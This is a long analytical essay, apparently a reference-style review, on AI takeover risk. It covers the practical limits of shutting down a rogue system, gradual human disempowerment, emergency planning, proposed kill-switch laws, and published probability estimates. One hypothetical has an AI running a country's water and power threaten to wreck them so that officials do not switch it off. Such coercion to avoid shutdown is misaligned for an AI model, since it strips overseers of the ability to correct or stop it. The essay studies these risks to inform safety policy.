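| Order networks to disconnect it | Internet companies | Many companies have to act, under untested legal powers |
| Cut the electricity | Utility or government | The site has backup power, or the system is running abroad |

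They conclude that American officials could not lawfully cut power to a rogue system quickly. If the companies involved did not cooperate, the government would probably have to go to court. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. The sites could also be hard to find, because many smaller facilities can run a model, which takes far less computing power than training one.

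These obstacles would delay a shutdown more than prevent it. Judges can issue orders, and backup generators run out of fuel if nobody delivers more. In a large enough emergency, officials might also ignore the legal obstacles. But Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that cutting the power would probably not work against an agent that could set itself up elsewhere before people found it.

### When shutdown itself would kill

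People who could switch the system off might still hesitate if it was running waterworks and hospitals, because those services could stop too. Sienicki and Sienicki note that an organisation can have the legal right and physical means to shut a system down but no workable way of managing without it.

Losing AI would already do harm. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world. After the events of June 2026, researchers at the University of Surrey advised countries to add the loss of access to advanced AI to their national risk registers. At present, most of the harm would probably be lost work. If AI ran essential services and nobody could take over, people would also die.

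Suppose an AI system runs the power and water supply of a country of 50 million people. Switching it off would kill 100,000 of them before engineers restored the supply. Officials think there is a 1% chance that the system will kill 20 million people if they leave it on. The expected number of deaths from leaving it on is 200,000, so switching it off would save lives on average. But officials might well wait, because switching it off would cause certain deaths, for which people would blame them, to prevent a catastrophe that would probably never happen.

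A threat could make officials even more reluctant to switch the system off. Suppose the system warns that it will wreck the power and water supply if anyone tries. Officials estimate a 5% chance that an attempt would fail and lead to 20 million deaths. The expected death toll from trying to switch it off is now about 1.1 million, while the expected toll from leaving it on is still 200,000. The system could deter a shutdown this way without harming anyone, and the threat might not have to be true, as long as officials believed it.

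Waiting looks much worse if the danger continues. A 1% risk every year adds up to about 18% over 20 years, or an expected 3.6 million deaths. Over that period, an immediate shutdown would be the better choice, despite the threat. Officials who expect to leave office in two years might still delay it, and the country could become more dependent on the system in the meantime.

Backups matter even before anyone needs them. If trained staff could run the waterworks by hand, for example, switching off the AI system might kill 1,000 people instead of 100,000 (both numbers are invented). Having spare equipment ready would also make the threat less frightening. These backups only work if they don't depend on the system they are supposed to replace.

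### Who would have the advantage?

People start with major advantages. They own the power stations, data centres and chip factories, and today's AI systems cannot last without human workers. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid licence, so that withdrawing the licence would cut off an AI system's computing power. Axios reports that versions of this technology already exist. They would need better protection against tampering, and countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate to ensure that all such chips had it.

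AI systems' main advantages are speed and numbers. In AISI's hardest cyber test, GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours to take over a simulated company network. A 30-minute response would have been quick enough if an alarm had gone off early, but it might be too slow against a faster system or after a late alarm. Stopping one copy also doesn't affect the others unless they depend on it.

Other AI systems could help people defend themselves. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, a RAND report by Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), recommends using AI in cyber defence. Defenders could have it search their own software for flaws, then fix them before an attacker finds them.

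However, finding a flaw would not always be enough. Power stations and waterworks often take a long time to update, because engineers can't restart the equipment whenever they want. In a takeover, people would also have to know which of their AI systems they could still trust.

*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a forum post, argues that the hope that AI systems on people's side could outfight rogue ones assumes people already have perfectly aligned systems, and that those systems never create anything that goes rogue. Even if both assumptions held, people might not fare well in the fighting.

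A related approach is to protect power grids and computer networks so well that no AI system can do catastrophic harm through them. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that, unlike containing one developer's system, this would also work against people who use AI to attack and against AI models that anyone can download. But defenders would have to protect a huge number of targets, while an attacker might need only a few weak ones.

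### Planning for an emergency

Most research on AI safety is about preventing a loss of control. Gruetzemacher (2026) instead proposes a framework for what to do afterwards. The framework covers response, which means containing the system and neutralising the threat, and resilience, which means preparing infrastructure and institutions so that the incident does less damage. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers set clear rules for escalating a problem and practise them regularly, and that governments consider making companies report serious incidents. Hodgson and colleagues recommend more wargames and more resilient infrastructure.

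RAND has also examined three last resorts for countering a rogue system that has already spread around the world: electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI built to fight the rogue system (Vermeer, 2025, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*). Vermeer told Vox that people suggest such "wild options" as if they were viable. The pulses and the shutdown could also damage the power and communications that people need to survive.

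China has gone further than many countries in writing plans for AI emergencies. China classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). A national standards committee drafted an emergency response guide for generative AI services in December 2024 and issued the final version in September 2025.

*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) notes that loss of control features in California's SB 53, a state AI safety law, and in a US Senate bill. In July 2026 Lieu and the Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require the largest developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut off their most powerful models, and would let the government order a shutdown. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day,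 according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Lieu argues that the June directive shows why the act is necessary, because officials had to improvise with a trade rule and had no option between doing nothing and a full shutdown.

The British government has rejected a similar idea. Computer Weekly described proposals to give a minister emergency powers to turn off data centres or AI systems that posed a significant risk. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office replied that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*). Such powers would do little against a system running on computers abroad.

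Colgan and colleagues find that current American proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision. Even if a law let officials order a shutdown within minutes, they would still have to find the right machines, reach the people who controlled them, and have another way to keep the water running.

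## Could people be displaced without any attack?

Even if no AI system plans a takeover, people could lose control of what they need to live by handing it over a little at a time. Researchers have described two main ways this could end in an existential catastrophe. In one, damage from many AI systems builds up until society collapses. In the other, the economy keeps growing but gradually stops serving people.

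### Disruptions that build up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses. Under the decisive hypothesis, a sudden, large-scale event destroys humanity or its prospects, as in Bostrom's paperclip example. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken the systems society relies on. Once the damage passes a critical threshold, one more shock causes a collapse from which people cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which individually minor emissions can together change the climate irreversibly.

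A superintelligence could disrupt almost every part of society at once. In the accumulative hypothesis, each AI system affects only a few parts, but the damage spreads because each problem makes others worse. For example, people who no longer trust the news might ignore an accurate warning about their drinking water.

Kasirzadeh's illustration takes place in 2040, when AI runs much of daily life and several problems have been growing for years:

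- Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible.
- Criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids.
- Democracies and dictatorships alike use AI for mass surveillance, and people censor themselves.
- Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth.
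- The world economy has split into an American bloc and a Chinese one.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order, and AI systems in hospitals and communication networks also begin to fail. Governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

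This scenario does include a deliberate cyberattack on electricity grids. Blackouts on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so they are not the modest final shock that the hypothesis describes. But the scenario doesn't require any AI system to seek power, and a severe solar storm might have the same effect as the cyberattack.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is much more connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good reason to think a collapse could spread around the world, but not that it would be permanent. Most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years. Even a far worse collapse would probably leave many survivors, and the scenario doesn't explain why they would never rebuild.

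### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that the economy, culture and the state serve people partly because they need people. People influence these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike and shop. The institutions also depend on human work, which gives them a reason to keep people alive, educated and fairly cooperative. No society has ever run without human labour, so it is hard to tell how much this dependence matters. If AI replaced human labour, people would lose this protection, and strikes and boycotts would lose much of their force.

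Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people get it by working. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers' pay has stayed at around 60% for more than a century.

Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. Growth then comes from adding computing power, and the pay for a job settles at the cost of the computing power needed to do it. Workers' share of the economy falls towards zero, though they would not necessarily become poorer. If they earned 60% of all income today, and the economy grew a hundredfold while their pay stayed the same, their share would fall to 0.6%. Companies would then have much less reason to make things for them.

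States depend on people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. Governments that live on oil revenue are often less responsive to their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect revenue from AI to have a similar effect. Norway is a hopeful exception. It has earned huge sums from oil and remains a democracy, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil.

Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. If AI systems could spread ideas among themselves, a harmful ideology might survive no matter how few people were left to believe it.

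Attempts to protect people in one of these areas can weaken their position in another. For example, if a government taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, people would rely on the state for their living at a time when it needed them less and less.

Competition would keep the handover going. A company that required human approval for every decision might lose business to faster rivals, and a country that did so might fall behind militarily. People would also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, so fewer people would be able to take the work back.

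Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have little influence over where society goes. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs even while the economy thrives. Relative disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe only if it were permanent, but absolute disempowerment could lead to extinction.

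### An economy without people

Critch and Krueger describe how economic displacement could go that far:

1. People set up companies that run themselves, hoping to make finance, supply chains or manufacturing more efficient.
2. These companies outcompete the ones that people run. Some move into mining, oil drilling and forestry, and supply the others with raw materials.
3. Together, the companies can sustain and expand an economy without people.
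4. People have nothing left that the companies need, so they lose their bargaining power.
5. The companies use up resources and produce waste until people can no longer live on Earth, unless the companies coordinate to protect them.

The fifth step applies the human fragility argument to an economy that nobody is in charge of.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) presents a similar sequence as a story. It starts with software that advises managers, who soon let it manage their staff directly. Nearly every company becomes fully automated or goes out of business. At first, life improves almost everywhere because goods become cheaper, and many people who lose their jobs receive enough money to retire. Meanwhile, automated companies in construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing trade more and more with one another.

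Auditors can't follow what these companies are doing, and even the directors can't tell whether the companies still serve people. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people rely on the companies for their basic needs and can't stop them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen begin to run out. In the best ending, people manage a shutdown that brings decades of hardship and possibly famine.

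People would probably run short of affordable food long before they ran short of oxygen. Suppose a field earns its owner $500 a year from wheat, and an AI company offers $5,000 a year to cover it with solar panels. If many owners accept such offers, food becomes scarcer and its price rises. Higher prices normally make farming profitable again, but only if hungry people can pay them. During the Irish famine of the 1840s, about a million people died while merchants kept exporting food that the poor could not afford. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a similar pathway, in which AI takes people's jobs until they cannot pay for what they need to survive.

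Poverty alone is unlikely to kill everyone, though. Families who own land and grow their own food can live without wages. For the last of them to die, someone would have to take their land, or environmental damage would have to make it impossible to farm. Governments would also have to let this happen or be unable to prevent it.

### Which premises change

Gradual disempowerment needs neither a hostile motive nor a sudden seizure of power. Most of the threshold argument's other premises remain in some form:

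| Premise | With an attack | With gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Control | AI systems seize control or misuse what people gave them | People hand over control, perhaps without any clear turning point |
| Lethality | AI systems cut off supplies or use weapons | Needed only for extinction, through poverty or environmental damage |
| Use | AI systems turn their power against people | Harm is a side effect of ordinary business and government |
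| No rescue | People cannot stop the attack in time | People cannot reverse the handover, or never agree to |
| Finality | The survivors die out or never regain control | People never regain control |
| Independence | Depends on the endpoint | Needed, because people can bargain while the economy relies on their work |

Kasirzadeh's scenario has fewer requirements. AI systems don't have to control anything or outlast people, because the catastrophe is the collapse of society itself.

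Gradual disempowerment adds the claims that people will keep delegating even as the drawbacks grow, and that they will eventually be unable to stop. But heavy delegation may be reversible. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people who delegate a great deal may still have the right to decide, other ways to get the work done, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

Little data exists on how far delegation has gone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the model was distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. Some users treated Claude as an authority, or asked it to script personal decisions and then appeared to follow the script word for word. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, signs of possible disempowerment became more common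 over time, but the researchers were not sure why.

A person could take back most of these decisions by closing the app. The argument depends much more on what companies and governments delegate, and there appear to be no comparable figures for them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and AI's share of the economy.

### Would people still own the economy?

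People who lost their wages could still own companies, land and shares. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. AI systems could invest for these owners. Even if AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax more than half of that income and give the revenue to people.

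People might need far less than that. If the economy grew a hundredfold, 1% of it would be worth as much as the whole economy is today. That would buy plenty of manufactured goods, but the supply of land would not grow a hundredfold, and people would bid for it against buyers with 99 times as much money.

Many people also own very little. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) warn that if AI took most jobs, people with few savings might be unable to support themselves. Those people would depend on redistribution, and everyone else would depend on the state to enforce their property rights.

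In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (AXRP, 2026), Assadi suggests that AI systems that owned property would want property rights to remain secure. They would not need to hire people, but taking people's property might disrupt the capital markets. This gives people some protection, but it is probably not very reliable. The United States took land from Native Americans throughout the nineteenth century while its capital markets flourished.

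Owning a lot at the start may not be enough to keep power either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. But many aristocratic families stayed rich for generations, so the example supports relative disempowerment much better than absolute.

### Would those in charge give up power?

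Davidson accepts that most people could lose influence, but doubts that everyone would. A few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies. They would have the legal authority to change course and, if their AI was honest, good advice about what was coming. Davidson therefore expects power to end up with a small group, which could be terrible for everyone else but would still leave humans in control of the future.

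Legal authority can become a formality. Britain's tax office collects money in the king's name, but the king doesn't decide how to spend it. English kings noticed they were losing power, though. Charles I was executed after a civil war, and James II lost his throne to an invasion that leading politicians had invited.

Leaders might also see the danger and still fail to cooperate. In a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author imagines an arms race in which every state has its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might compete to be the first to commit to threats. The commenter was unsure whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone becomes more intelligent.

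Part of this disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Davidson thinks the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either leave a few people in power or require AI to be at least somewhat misaligned, a problem that millions of AI researchers would have years to fix. He also thinks handing decisions to well-aligned AI might be good for people. Kulveit and colleagues reply that every AI system could do what its operator wants while society as a whole drifts away from what people want. The company that buys farmland for solar panels may have a perfectly obedient AI system. An AI system that looked after humanity's interests might refuse to make the purchase, but companies may not want to buy such a system.

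### Would people notice and push back?

A gradual process gives people time to respond. Davidson argues that people will understand the problem much better once it begins, and that almost everyone would have a strong reason to solve it if it threatened everyone.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues on related grounds. Their scenarios contain many feedback loops that make matters worse but none that correct them, as if people would not resist being displaced. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, people have gone on hunger strike against advanced AI, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals,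 who may be better at organising.

The historical examples are only partly reassuring. The Luddites failed to stop the machines, and most of their descendants became better off because factories still needed workers. If AI could do all the work, protesters would have less bargaining power, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-powered police and surveillance to make protest harder. But protesters might only need to keep people in charge of farms, waterworks and power stations, which is a much smaller demand than stopping AI altogether.

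They would also have to recognise the problem in time. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control in armed forces could decline so subtly that nobody would notice until people had already given up their authority. This seems less likely with food and water because people quickly notice when they can't afford to eat, but they might not notice when the last engineer who can run the waterworks by hand retires.

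Countries will probably not all make the same choices. Jedlička expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a permanent, worldwide loss of control less likely. One country that kept people in charge of its essential services could preserve skills that others had lost. Kulveit and colleagues worry that such a country would become poorer and weaker than its rivals. It might then have to either automate too or rely on them not to take its land.

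## How do researchers estimate how likely this is?

AI has never caused an existential catastrophe, so researchers cannot calculate the risk from past cases the way insurers do for house fires. Every published estimate relies on judgement. Some researchers split the question into steps and estimate each one, while others ask experts or people with a good forecasting record. The estimates range from about 0.1% to more than 75%.

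### Multiplying premises

The best-known step-by-step estimate comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), by a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, an organisation that funds research on AI risk. Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy; that make and carry out plans; and that understand fairly accurately what they could achieve by gaining power over people. He calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

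His argument has six premises, and his estimate for each one assumes that the earlier ones are true. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on short-term questions about politics and economics, about the same premises.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 80% |
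| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some of them seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
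| All six, multiplied together | 5.1% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith rounded his overall estimate to 5%, then raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. The superforecasters gave a median of 1% for the whole argument, five times what their answers on the individual premises imply. They rated the first three premises together as twice as likely as Carlsmith did, and the last three as about one-fiftieth as likely.

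Most of the threshold argument lies within the fifth premise, the step from serious failures to permanent disempowerment. Carlsmith notes that $1 trillion is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is very far from the end of human control. If his other five estimates stay the same, the total depends on this step as follows:

| Chance that the failures grow into disempowerment | Total risk by 2070 |
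|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 2.6% |
| 40% (Carlsmith's estimate) | 5.1% |
| 80% | 10.3% |
| 100% | 12.8% |

Two people could therefore agree about everything else and still differ twentyfold about the total.

The first two premises look more likely to be true now than they did in 2021. Companies already sell AI agents that plan for hours, and some can break into networks that experts designed to keep them out. Treating both premises as certain and keeping Carlsmith's other numbers would raise his original total to 9.9%. This adjustment assumes that faster progress doesn't affect the other premises, but it might do so by leaving less time for safety research.

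Carlsmith calls his numbers unstable and says readers should treat them as very tentative. When he used the most pessimistic values he found reasonable, the overall probability came to about 40%. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk, reviewed the report and put the risk by 2070 at 77% or more.

### When premises stand or fall together

Suppose two premises each have a 50% chance of being true. The chance that both are true is 25% if they are independent, but 50% if they must be either both true or both false. With six such premises, the chance that all are true is 1.6% if they are independent and 50% if they must be all true or all false.

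The probability of A and B equals the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B *given A*. Carlsmith's method follows this rule, so it allows for premises that depend on one another. But it is hard to imagine that the earlier premises have already come true when estimating a later one. For example, if AI systems controlled a country's water and power and had turned them against people, the usual safeguards would probably have failed already, so the chance of people stopping the systems in time would be lower than it looks today.

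In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver made an estimate this way. He listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave him roughly even odds at each, and arrived at about 2%, but Trump won. Events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen, but a candidate who survives the first few stages is usually stronger than people thought, so the estimate should have given Trump better odds at the later stages.

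Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. A second cause is that people dislike giving any step a probability close to 100%. Anyone who divides an argument into ten steps and gives each a 90% chance will get a total of 35%, even if several steps are practically certain.

Carlsmith discusses these problems and points out that using fewer premises can hide several things that all have to happen. He also notes that a catastrophe could occur even if one of his premises were false. For example, someone might build an APS system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

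Some of Carlsmith's reviewers objected that he lists only what has to go wrong. A good future might also require many things to go right, so his approach could make the risk look too low.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues start from survival instead. In their calculation, humanity is destroyed only if all four of their survival stories fail: a technical plateau (the science is too hard), a cultural plateau (people ban the research), alignment (the systems have safe goals) and oversight (people catch the dangerous ones). The calculation takes the chance that the first story fails, multiplies it by the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. Cappelen and colleagues work through five imaginary people's views, giving each story's chance of success if the earlier ones fail:

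| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity is destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

The optimist is nine times as confident as the pessimist about each story, but their estimates of the chance of destruction differ by a factor of 6,561. Cappelen and colleagues also consider someone who gives each story a 5% to 25% chance, and put the resulting risk at roughly 24% to 81%. The lower figure should be about 32% (0.75⁴).

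They conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. To keep the estimate at or below 5%, someone who is 80% sure that powerful AI will never arrive must still be at least 75% sure that alignment or oversight would work if it did. They think the difficulties facing each story make such confidence hard to justify.

This is a fair challenge to anyone who dismisses the risk, but the 5% depends on the number of stories. Adding a fifth story with a 50% chance of success would cut the moderate optimist's estimate from 6.25% to about 3.1%. Cappelen and colleagues say readers could add "other survival stories" but don't do that calculation themselves. Two candidates from the threshold argument are that AI systems might depend on people too much to destroy them, and that some people might survive and recover. Cappelen and colleagues also define destruction broadly and cover a few thousand years, so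 their results are not comparable with Carlsmith's for 2070.

### Fault trees

Engineers who assess nuclear power plants often draw a fault tree. The disaster goes at the top, and below it are the events that could cause it, then the causes of those events. An AND gate means all the causes below it must occur, while an OR gate means one is enough.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew such a tree for an AI system that repeatedly improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people. In their model, a catastrophe requires six conditions, joined by AND gates:

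1. Superintelligence is possible through this kind of self-improvement.
2. People build the first system that can start the process.
3. Containment fails, so the resulting system gains a decisive strategic advantage.
4. People fail to give it safe goals.
5. It does not adopt safe goals by itself.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on its unsafe goals.

Barrett and Baum did not assign probabilities, because they thought many of the values were too uncertain to estimate without much more research. The tree still shows where people could intervene, since preventing any one of the six conditions would prevent the catastrophe by this route. They assume that losing control to a superintelligence is not a catastrophe in itself, so the tree leaves out permanent disempowerment that causes no further harm.

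Each route added under an OR gate raises the total probability, just as each condition added under an AND gate lowers it. Suppose AI systems could gain control of essential services by four independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, and a fifth such route would raise it to 41%. Leaving a route out of a fault tree therefore understates the risk, and leaving out a safeguard overstates it. Nuclear engineers can check their trees against records of how often pumps and valves fail, but no such records exist for the conditions in Barrett and Baum's tree.

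### A simulation with borrowed numbers

A preprint posted in June 2026 filled in a similar tree with numbers. The researchers wanted the probability that people would lose control of advanced AI by 2070. They listed six threats, each with two or three barriers that might stop it, and multiplied the threat's starting probability by the chance that every barrier would fail. For AI that deceives its developers about its goals, the calculation was:

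20% × 60% × 50% × 45% = 2.7%

The first number is the starting probability. The others are the chances that three barriers fail: training the system to accept correction, monitoring it, and using alignment methods that work on more capable systems. The researchers added up the results for all six threats. They then repeated the calculation 1,000 times with slightly different inputs (a Monte Carlo simulation). The median was 12.8%, and 90% of results fell between 11.3% and 14.4%.

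That range is much too narrow to reflect how uncertain the risk is. The simulation varied each input independently, so high values for some inputs usually offset low values for others. But experts might be wrong about many inputs in the same direction. Setting every input to the bottom of its range gives a total of about 4%, and setting every input to the top gives about 30%.

The model's inputs came from earlier opinions, including Carlsmith's report, surveys of AI researchers, policy reports and discussions on an internet forum. For many barriers, the researchers found no published failure rate and inferred one from general remarks. They present the match between their result and expert estimates as support for the model, but expert estimates were also among its inputs.

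The preprint also reports an average severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10 if people do lose control, and presents this as a sign that society could limit the damage. This appears to be a mistake, because the published formula already multiplies the severity by the 12.8% chance of losing control. Dividing by that chance gives about 14, which is above the scale's maximum because the model adds together six overlapping consequences. A more informative figure is the model's probability of about 2.9% by 2070 for the worst group of outcomes, which covers marginalisation, disempowerment and extinction.

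The simulation's result depends most on the starting probabilities of the six threats, which are also the inputs with the least evidence behind them. Changing these probabilities moved the total between 8.2% and 17.9%, while changing any one group of barriers moved it much less.

### Scenario writers and insurers

A fault tree can only include events that someone has thought of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, regard this as the main weakness of current risk analysis, because some of the harms AI could do have never occurred to anyone. They propose a process with three groups of people:

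1. Scenario writers describe possible catastrophes in detail, including what would cause each one and what might limit it.
2. Insurance underwriters estimate how likely each scenario is and how much damage it would do.
3. Decision-makers combine the results.

The groups would repeat the process many times, gradually moving events from the unimagined category to the imagined one. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In 2024 a government programme asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, including damaged property, interrupted business and workers' medical costs.

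The mathematics comes from insurance. If N disasters happen in a given period and the losses are Z₁, Z₂ and so on, the total loss is

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

In the simplest version, the average loss per year is the average number of disasters per year multiplied by the average loss from each. If AI caused one disaster every fifty years on average, and each cost an average of $500 billion, the average loss would be $10 billion a year.

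Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the writers and underwriters independent of each other. This is a good precaution because psychologists have found that people often judge a detailed story to be more likely than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely. In a 1982 experiment, professional forecasters who were asked about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in diplomatic relations with America gave a higher probability than those who were asked about the break alone. An underwriter who helped write a scenario might be especially prone to this error.

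The process would suit disasters that the economy survives. Underwriters could estimate the cost of a week or a month without power, which would be useful evidence for the early premises of the threshold argument. The formula does not fit extinction, because extinction could happen only once and would leave nobody to make a claim. The RAND team also worked from scenarios, but it asked whether each one could kill everyone, not how probable it was. Carpenter and colleagues have tested their proposal only in a mathematical model, so it is unclear how well underwriters would assess unprecedented events.

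### What AI researchers think

The largest survey on the question is by Katja Grace and colleagues, who published it in January 2024 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they questioned people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 responded, or about 15% of those they contacted. They asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with three different wordings for different groups:

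| Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause this | 5% | 16% |
| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes this | 10% | 19% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause this within 100 years | 5% | 14% |

The second question covers only some of the ways AI could cause such an outcome, so its answer should not be higher than the first. It was twice as high, which suggests that many respondents did not have a settled estimate. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high probabilities. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

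The questions combine extinction with disempowerment, so nobody can tell from the answers how many deaths respondents expected. Someone who thinks AI will permanently rule a prosperous humanity could give the same answer as someone who expects it to kill everyone. People who worry about AI may also have been more likely to respond.

AI experts may not know the arguments about AI's risks. In a survey of 111 AI experts that Severin Field published in 2025, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the main theoretical reason for expecting AI systems to seek power, though 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

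### The forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, used a more demanding method. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts made predictions, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
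|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

These questions concern deaths, so disempowerment without mass killing does not count. Neither outcome quite matches the Lethality premise, which requires the deaths of most people. The experts here specialized in AI, but the tournament also included experts on nuclear war, disease and other dangers. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a summary of the tournament, reports that the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 6% among experts of all kinds and 1% among superforecasters.

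The answers to the two AI questions give a rough estimate of Finality. Dividing each group's extinction figure by its figure for mass death suggests that if AI killed a tenth of humanity by 2100, the superforecasters would put the chance of near-extinction at around 18% and the AI experts at around 25%. These estimates are quite close, but the groups differ almost sixfold on how likely AI is to kill that many people. The estimates are approximate because a ratio of medians can differ from the typical forecaster's own ratio.

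Some teams discussed how hard it would be to kill everyone. Sceptical forecasters argued that the logistics would be extremely difficult, that millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI system would have little reason to make the effort to reach them. Others replied that AI might have many methods, including attacks on supply chains, and would need to succeed only once. The teams also disagreed about the Control premise. Some expected people to keep AI away from critical systems because of the danger, while others thought AI would be too efficient for people to refuse.

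The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to score forecasts for accuracy, so it rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of the risk. The top fifth of the superforecasters put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of the AI experts, only five people, put it at 0.24%. The superforecasters' advantage at this task came from predicting one another, which might only show that they knew one another's views.

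Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They suggest that people looked for evidence to support what they already believed, because no outcome would embarrass them for decades. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others were. At least one participant has said there was hardly any arguing in their group, so the tournament may not have been a strong test of persuasion.

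The two groups also differed in their ties to the effective altruism movement, many of whose members consider AI a leading threat to humanity. About 42% of the experts had attended one of the movement's meetings, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Carlsmith acknowledges a similar problem in his own case, because most of the people he discusses the subject with are already concerned about it.

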